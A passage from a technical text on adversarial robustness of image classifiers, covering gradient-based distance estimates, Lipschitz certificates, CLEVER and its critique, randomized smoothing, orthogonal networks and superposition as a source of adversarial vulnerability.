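Confidence also shrinks the loss gradient, which makes comparing loss gradients between models difficult. For example, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, averaged the $\ell_2$ norm of each training image's loss gradient over all epochs. They found that adversarial training on CIFAR-100 shifted the distribution of these averages upwards, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it made the average norm far smaller on ImageNet.

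The two results don't necessarily conflict. Ramesh and colleagues rescaled their averages, so their plot doesn't show absolute sizes, and the averages include early epochs, when a network's predictions for most images are still uncertain. The fully trained network's gradients might well be smaller.

But even after training, a robust network can have a larger loss gradient than an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 15 on an image and a margin gradient with an $\ell_2$ norm of 30. An adversarially trained network has a margin of 2 on the same image and a margin gradient with a norm of 1. With two classes, the networks compare as follows.

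| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 15 | 2 |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 30 | 1 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | 0.000009 | 0.12 |
| Margin divided by the norm of its gradient | 0.5 | 2 |

The adversarially trained network has a loss gradient about 13,000 times as large as the other network's, although its estimated distance to the decision boundary is four times as long. Such cases are most likely on training images, where confidence is highest.

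Comparing loss gradients is more informative when they come from the same network. Ramesh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one, and accuracy fell steadily from the training images with the smallest average gradients to those with the largest. Saturation helps this comparison because an image that the network is unsure about has a larger factor $1-p_y$, which increases its gradient, and is usually closer to the decision boundary, which makes it easier to attack.

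They also used these averages to choose training data. Ordinary training on the 60% of CIFAR-10 images with the smallest gradients gave 56.1% accuracy under the weak attack, compared with 49.5% for a random 60%. Clean accuracy was 89.6% instead of 93.3%.

The size of the loss gradient is a reasonable way to compare the robustness of networks that have the same design and similar confidence. This may be why it ranked Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks so well. For other networks, it is safer to compare the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, because rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the quotient unchanged. This quotient also fails when the gradient is shattered. For the classifier that rounds its inputs, the margin gradient is zero and the quotient is infinite, but a perturbation of just over 0.15 changes the prediction.

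## Guaranteed minimum perturbations from bounds on the gradient

Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient at the image can overestimate the distance to an error, because the margin may fall much faster a short distance away. Dividing instead by the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood, which is hard to find, gives a distance that never exceeds the true one, so no attack, known or unknown, can succeed within it.

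### The bound

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $g_j(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$ its lead over a rival class $j$. Choose a radius $R$, and let $K_j$ be the largest dual norm of this lead's gradient within that radius:

$$K_j = \max_{\|y-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

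Then no perturbation $\delta$ changes the prediction if

$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\Big\{\min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{K_j},\; R\Big\}$$

The proof follows the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. If $\delta$ is no longer than $R$, every point on the line lies inside the neighbourhood. By Hölder's inequality, the lead therefore falls by at most $K_j$ per unit of distance, which gives

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - K_j\,\|\delta\|_p$$

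The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is less than $g_j(x)/K_j$. If this holds for every other class $j$, the classifier still predicts $c$. The guarantee only covers perturbations up to size $R$, because $K_j$ bounds the gradient only within that distance of $x$. Any $R$ gives a valid guarantee, so one can choose the $R$ that guarantees the largest distance.

$K_j$ is a Lipschitz constant of the lead, an upper limit on how much the lead can change per unit of input change within a region. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the bound equals the first-order estimate and is exact.

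### A function that is flat at the input and steep nearby

Let $t$ be the change to a single input coordinate, and let the margin be

$$m(t) = 1 - 0.1t - 990t^3$$

At $t = 0$ the margin is 1 and is falling by 0.1 per unit, so the first-order estimate of the distance is 10. The margin actually reaches zero at $t = 0.1$, so the estimate is a hundred times too large. The steepest slope within a distance $R$ is $0.1 + 2970R^2$, which gives the following guarantees.

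| Radius $R$ | Steepest slope | Margin divided by steepest slope | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| 0.0694 | 14.4 | 0.0694 | 0.0694 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 118.9 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The best choice guarantees a distance of 0.0694, about 31% less than the true 0.1. Larger neighbourhoods give worse guarantees because they include steep stretches beyond the point where the prediction has already changed. Hein and Andriushchenko prefer a local limit on the gradient for a similar reason. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and very steep between classes, so a limit over all possible inputs would reflect only the steep parts.

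The bound can be computed for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. Within an $\ell_2$ distance $R$ of the image, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector $u$ changes by at most $R\|u\|_2$, which limits how steep that unit can become. Combining these limits over all pairs of units gives an upper limit on the gradient norm. With more layers, the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows rapidly.

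### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a simpler method that works at any depth. If one layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, together they can stretch it by at most a factor of 6. In $\ell_2$, the factor for a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the factor for ReLU is 1. Multiplying the factors for all the layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), the resulting constants were very large, and Szegedy and colleagues took this as a preliminary explanation of adversarial examples.

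A large product doesn't prove that the network is sensitive, though, because each factor measures the most its layer can stretch any input, and different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

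ReLU units widen the gap. A network can compute $|u|$ as $\max(0,u) + \max(0,-u)$. Each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, but the output never changes faster than the input because the two units are never active together. Finlay and colleagues warn that the gap can grow exponentially with the number of layers, since the product does not account for the activation function. Even with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko's local limits were up to 8 times smaller than those from the older method.

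A developer might instead use the largest gradient norm on the training images, but Finlay and colleagues point out that this can be a gross underestimate, since the true maximum may lie between the images. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.1 at the input but 14.4 at a distance of 0.0694.

### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the maximum by sampling around each image and extrapolating. They call the resulting score CLEVER ("Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness"). For an image and a rival class $j$, they compute it as follows.

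1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image.
2. Compute the dual norm of the gradient of $g_j$ at each point, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its upper endpoint.
5. Divide the lead $g_j(x)$ by that endpoint. The score is this quotient or 5, whichever is smaller.

The fit relies on a theorem about the largest of many independent random values. As the number of values grows, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three families, if it approaches anything. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, as the gradient norm does. Its cumulative distribution is

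$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a$$

and $G(y) = 1$ beyond $a$, so the fitted $a$ serves as the estimate of the largest gradient norm. A statistical test found no significant misfit for nearly all images. However, a good fit to the sampled values can't rule out a steep region that no sample hit.

The samples also lie far from the image, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. If the points are spread evenly through an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image, as the paper describes, the chance that a given point lies within 4.9 of the image is about $10^{-27}$. The score therefore depends on gradients at points about 5 from the image, although attacks on the paper's CIFAR-10 networks typically succeeded within 0.3.

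The table compares average scores with the average size of the perturbations that attacks needed. The $\ell_2$ attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack is an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. Attacks on ImageNet must produce a randomly chosen target class, while attacks on the smaller datasets succeed with any wrong class.

| Network | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_2$ score | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ score |
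|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The $\ell_2$ scores are between 37% and 78% of the attack distances, and the $\ell_\infty$ scores between about 10% and 20%. The true minimum could lie anywhere below the attack distance, so we can't tell from these averages whether the attacks or the scores are closer to it. CLEVER is computed from the class scores before the softmax, so saturation doesn't affect it. Its scores for the distilled network are only modestly higher, as are the attack distances.

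CLEVER scores sometimes exceed the length of a perturbation that works, which a true lower bound could never do. On Inception-v3, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the length of the perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 23% of images with random target classes and 25% with the least likely class, compared with at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks. The average score can also be too high. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, it was 0.599 against the runner-up class, more than twice the 0.262 that the attack needed. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound and note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

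### Goodfellow's objection

Three months later, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the score has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace. As a counterexample, he takes any fragile network and adds a step that rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets the best possible score, even though it is about as fragile as before.

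CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp. This makes the constant finite, but samples will almost always miss the ramps. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion input values, and if each ramp takes up a trillionth of a step, the chance that none of these values lands on a ramp is about 99.8%. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem still holds for this network because the true maximum gradient norm includes the ramps, but the minimum perturbation it guarantees is almost zero.

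Goodfellow adds that computers round every number, so on a real machine any function that isn't constant changes in jumps and never strictly meets the theory's conditions. This is usually harmless, but if some units saturate until their gradients round to zero, the score, which is only an estimate of a bound, rises without any warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is a tool for developers, who know what their own network does to its input. If the network rounds its input, the developer can treat the rounding as the identity in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues do when they attack such defences. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, and neither reducing each colour value of the input from 8 bits to 3 nor compressing the input as a JPEG made the network look more robust. With random target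 classes, the average $\ell_2$ score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with the reduced colour values and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know about such a problem may be able to correct for it. He was worried about cases they don't notice. The correction also doesn't restore the guarantee, because it measures the slope of a different function from the one that classifies the image. For the four-coordinate classifier with rounded inputs, the corrected score would be 0.2, but a perturbation of just over 0.15 is enough to change the classification.

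The reply also introduces a second-order score, which combines the gradient at the image with an estimate of the largest curvature nearby. If $b$ is the gradient's norm and $a$ is the largest curvature, the margin after a perturbation of size $s$ is at least $m - bs - \tfrac{1}{2}as^2$, and the score is the $s$ at which this lower bound reaches zero. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class. The curvature is also estimated from samples, so the same objection applies.

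An estimate becomes a certificate when it uses an upper limit on the gradient that provably holds at every point of the neighbourhood. The largest sampled gradient can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so dividing by it may give a distance that is too long. A certified distance may be far shorter than the true minimum perturbation, but it is never longer.

### Smoothing a classifier

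One way to get a provable limit is to blur the classifier. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If $p_k$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets label $k$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_k)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance, whatever the original classifier looks like. The gap between the top two classes, $A$ and $B$, can therefore close at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and the vote can't change within a distance of

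$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the user has to estimate them from many noisy copies of the input. This makes each prediction slow, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The alternative is to design every layer so that it can't stretch distances. The usual choice is an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. All its singular values are 1, so the product over any number of layers is also 1. An orthogonal matrix stretches no direction more than another, which removes the mismatch between layers that made the product such a loose bound for ordinary networks.

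If the whole network has an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation of length $s$ moves the vector of class scores by at most $s$. The most damaging movement lowers the top score and raises its rival's by the same amount, $s/\sqrt{2}$ each, which closes the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,s$. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

can then change the prediction. The certificate takes a single forward pass and no gradients.

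A measurement on one CIFAR-10 image in Brau and colleagues' tutorial shows how much the Lipschitz constant matters. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified distance was 0.24.

Developers keep the matrices orthogonal in three ways:

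- They add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the training loss. This only brings the matrix close to orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
- They compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. For a 2×2 matrix this is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
- They start with an orthogonal matrix and make every training update a rotation of it.

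A known Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a large minimum perturbation, because the margins may be tiny. A network with a fixed constant can't enlarge its margins just by scaling up its scores, as an ordinary network can, so training has to move the decision boundary away from the images. A common method subtracts $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss is low only if that score originally exceeded the others by at least that much.

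The certificate can still be shorter than the true distance, since the margin may fall more slowly than the gradient bound allows. With two classes, the certificate is exact if the gradient of the score difference has length 1 all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call such models signed distance classifiers. For these classifiers, the first-order estimate also equals the size of the minimal perturbation.

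### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report higher certified accuracies than earlier networks of this kind at nearly every radius they tested. Their largest model has 2 billion parameters. They update its orthogonal matrices by rotation and replace convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the channels by one position. They prove that shifts are essentially the only length-preserving convolutions on a single channel (with wrap-around edges), because the kernel must have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

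All the radii in the table are in $\ell_2$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
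| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's improvement over BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, depends on the dataset. At a radius of 36/255, BRONet's certified accuracy was 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt gains only half a point with about 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet used generated images for its result and LipNeXt didn't. Without them, BRONet reached 37.6%. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

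These radii are small. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65/255. A perturbation that changes every value by the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. None of the AutoAttack results given earlier has the same dataset, norm and radius as a result in the table, so they can't show how far certified accuracy is below accuracy under attack.

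These guarantees come with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. The better of the two ImageNet networks classifies 57.0% of these images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained. Transformers are hard to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the tutorial, no known transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

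### Certificates computed by real software

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but programs round numbers when they compute it. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, an earlier certified network. Brau and colleagues report that in one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if all the certificates were correct.

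Some programs also underestimate the Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. Sampling can cause the same error in CLEVER. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the value from above, so stopping it early only makes the certified distance smaller.

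LipNeXt depends on rounding in another way. To save time, it computes its rotations with a shortened series. This leaves the matrices slightly off orthogonal, so once per epoch it replaces each one with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also trains in a 16-bit number format. Its constant is 1 in theory, but the trained network's constant depends on how accurately the software carries out these steps.

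## Changing one internal coefficient: features that share dimensions

The first-order rule also applies to internal coefficients, such as how strongly a hidden layer represents stripes. Changing such a coefficient often takes a smaller perturbation than expected, because networks store many features in overlapping directions. An attacker can therefore change one feature by changing others that overlap with it.

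### The gradient of a coefficient

Researchers often describe the $m$ values of a hidden layer as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a unit vector in the layer's $m$-dimensional space and represents one feature, such as "striped". The coefficient $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. This description is a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

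Later layers receive only $h$, not the separate $a_j$. They can recover a coefficient by projecting $h$ onto a readout direction $r_i$, which gives $c_i(x) = r_i \cdot h(x)$. By the chain rule, the input gradient of this coefficient is

$$\nabla_x c_i = J^\top r_i, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ has a row for each hidden value and a column for each input coordinate. A backward pass that starts at the hidden layer with the vector $r_i$ computes $J^\top r_i$ without building $J$. To first order, changing the coefficient by $c$ takes a perturbation of size $c / \|J^\top r_i\|_*$.

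Suppose the readout direction is the feature's own direction $v_i$. Then

$$c_i = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, a_j, \qquad \nabla_x c_i = \nabla a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, \nabla a_j$$

The sums are interference from other features, and they are zero if all the directions are orthogonal. If another feature overlaps with this one by only 0.1 but has a gradient 20 times as long, it contributes twice as much to the coefficient's gradient as this feature does.

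An $m$-dimensional space has only $m$ orthogonal directions, so if a layer represents more than $m$ features, some of them must overlap. This is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any given image and so don't interfere. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in ordinary images.

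### Three features in two dimensions

Take three input numbers, each measuring one feature, and a hidden layer with two dimensions. The layer stores the features as unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. The first coefficient is then

$$c_1 = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

and its input gradient is $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$. With three orthogonal directions, which would need a third dimension, the gradient would be $(1, 0, 0)$. The table shows what it takes to raise the coefficient by 0.3.

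| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Size | Size with orthogonal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (0.15, −0.15, −0.15) | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| $\ell_2$ | (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.245 | 0.3 |
| $\ell_1$ | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The attacker can raise the first coefficient without changing the first input by using the perturbation $(0, -0.3, -0.3)$, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.424. This would be impossible with orthogonal features. It also requires that the other two inputs can decrease. If they are already zero and can't be negative, the attacker can use the overlap only to lower the coefficient.

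The effect grows with the number of features. If $k$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the $\ell_2$ norm of each coefficient's gradient is $\sqrt{k/m}$. For 90 features in 30 dimensions this is 1.73, so the smallest perturbation that makes the same change has an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.17 instead of 0.3. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient can be as large as 14.3, so the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm that works could fall to about 0.02.

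But an easily moved coefficient doesn't always make the prediction fragile. Suppose the three coefficients are class scores, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. Each score equals $1.5\,x_i - 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$. The subtracted part is the same for every class, so the largest input always gets the highest score, and no perturbation can cause an error without changing the correct class.

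With four features in two dimensions, this is no longer true. If the first feature points opposite the third and the second opposite the fourth, with the two pairs at right angles, the first two scores are $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 - x_4$. For the input $(1, 0.6, 0, 0)$, the first class leads by 0.4. Adding the perturbation $(-0.134, 0.134, 0.134, 0)$ makes the second class win narrowly, although the first input is still the largest, at 0.866 against 0.734 for the second. The perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.232, while making the second input equal to the first would have taken 0.283.

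### Coefficients that are switched off

Many coefficients pass through a ReLU, so $a = \max(0, u)$, where $u = r \cdot h + b$ and $b$ is a bias. When $u$ is negative, the coefficient is zero and stays zero under any tiny change to the input. Its gradient is therefore zero, and estimating the required perturbation size by dividing by the gradient's norm would give infinity.

Working with $u$, the value before the ReLU, avoids this problem. To first order, the smallest perturbation that reaches the threshold has size $-u/\|\nabla_x u\|_*$, and the smallest that reaches an activation of $c$ has size $(c-u)/\|\nabla_x u\|_*$.

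If the first coefficient of the three-feature example has a bias of −0.2 and the input is $(0, 0.4, 0.4)$, then $u$ is −0.6. The gradient of $u$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.225, so the coefficient switches on after a perturbation of size 0.49 and reaches 0.3 at 0.735. Counting only the rise from zero to 0.3 would give 0.245, a third of the true figure. In a deep network, $u$ may itself depend on earlier units that are switched off, in which case its gradient can be misleading too.

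A network also uses negative biases to suppress interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this works only while the total interference stays small. If 50 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and an attacker increases each one's activation by 0.1, each contributes 0.01. Together they contribute 0.5, enough to overcome a bias of −0.2.

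### A classifier with too few dimensions

Testing whether overlap causes adversarial examples is hard in real networks, because nobody has a complete list of the features or can calculate the true class of an altered photograph. Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task that avoids both problems. The input has $k$ blocks of numbers, one per class. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum.

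The network is linear. It compresses the input into $m$ hidden values and computes the class scores from those:

$$h = W_e\, x, \qquad z = W_d\, h$$

When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap. The trained networks were still more than 95% accurate. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the predicted class without changing the true class.

Let $w_c$ be row $c$ of $W_d$, the direction from which the network reads class $c$. Their Proposition 1 gives the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for raising the score of a target class $t$ relative to the original class $s$:

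$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

This is the usual $\ell_2$ rule applied to the difference between two scores, and it is exact because the network is linear. In the trained networks, each class's input numbers entered the hidden layer along nearly the same direction that the network used to compute that class's score. The attack therefore moves the numbers in block $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. In the four-feature example, the best attack from the first class to the second is $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$, up to scale. It moves the third and fourth inputs as far as the first two, even though the third and fourth don't affect which of the first two is larger.

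Stevinson and colleagues then compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was about zero. Adding biases and a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for 30 and 90 classes.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. PGD follows the loss gradient, which in a linear network is a weighted sum of the directions in Proposition 1, one for each rival class. When one rival dominates the sum, PGD must end up near the predicted direction, with or without superposition. Attacks that don't backpropagate agreed less well with the prediction. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions and a smaller budget, the similarity was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients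 from the network's outputs, and 0.55 for Square Attack.

The comparison with uncompressed networks is more convincing. When $m$ equals $k$, the network learns orthogonal class directions, so each score depends only on its own block. An attacker who changes the prediction therefore also changes the right answer, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any budget tested. The next table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

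| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The main reason for the drop can't be the number of classes, which also rises along each row and might make the task harder in itself. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

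In another test, they kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

The attack depends on the directions along which features are stored, as well as on the number of dimensions. Suppose two networks store the first class along $(1, 0)$ and the second along $(0, 1)$. One network stores a third class halfway between them, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the other stores it along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. In the first network, an attack from the first class to the second leaves the third class's input unchanged, because $w_3 \cdot (w_2 - w_1)$ is zero. In the second network, the same product is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the attack strongly lowers that input.

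### Why attacks transfer

Perturbations computed on one network often fool another. This may be because the formula depends only on the overlaps between hidden directions. Rotating all of these directions together doesn't change the overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks whose features have the same arrangement, up to a rotation, should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

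Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how inputs occur together in the training data. Networks tend to reduce interference between features that are often active together, so correlated data leave them less freedom in arranging the features. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starts and compared all 45 pairs.

| Training data | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
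|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes active together, in a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

In the independent case, almost no attacks transferred between the networks, even though they all learned the same task with high accuracy from the same kind of data.

### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test whether the account holds for images, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers and inserted a linear layer with $m$ outputs just before the classification step. The class directions $w_c$ are then rows of the final weight matrix, so their overlaps can be computed directly from the weights.

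For every successful attack, they computed the perturbation's first-order effect on each class's score, $\nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$, and the effect that the overlaps predict, $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. They measured the correlation between the two across classes, leaving out the original and target classes, where agreement is guaranteed. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

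The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with PGD at 2/255.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the predicted effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell in the same way on three other datasets and in two other architectures. Some of this fall results from how the correlation is measured. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores. The attack has to move those two numbers towards the target class, so its effects on the other classes are almost certain to resemble the prediction. With ten dimensions, the class directions barely overlap, so there is little to predict.

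The last row is the most important for the size of a perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that compression doesn't just make networks fragile in general. Compression lowered accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions from 77.2% to 50.2%, along with clean accuracy, but hardly changed accuracy under attack. The row is also evidence against a strong version of their account. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the network remained about as easy to fool. Among images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack was highest with the tightest bottleneck, at 20% compared with 15.5%.

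In these networks, overlap in the last layer seems to have more effect on which classes an attack disturbs than on how small the attack can be. This result could be misleading because attacks with a budget of 2/255 already succeed on most images, and a smaller budget might reveal a difference. The earlier layers may also have features in superposition, which a bottleneck at the end doesn't remove.

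This pattern can appear without a bottleneck. In transformers with a 384-dimensional final layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network used (those needed to explain 95% of the variance) from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That experiment also measured only the pattern of the attacks, not their size.

The explanation for transfer also has limits outside the artificial task. Image classifiers trained from scratch with different random initializations arranged their classes similarly, such as placing "cat" near "dog". But when the researchers fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, spaced the classes about equally and ordered them differently in each run.

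Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and in a network with plenty of dimensions for its features, that weakness may be something other than superposition.

### Raising and lowering superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues had already suggested the link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their models squeeze a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and try to reconstruct the list from it:

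$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The model stores only as many features as it has dimensions when the features are dense, meaning that many are present at once. It stores more when they are sparse, because they then rarely interfere with each other. The researchers can therefore control superposition by changing how sparse the features are in the data, and they found that models with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

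Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. Their attack takes one $\ell_2$ gradient step, 10% as long as an average input, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The step begins from a slightly noisy starting point so that switched-off units don't block the gradient. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. With the earlier attack, which targets one output feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

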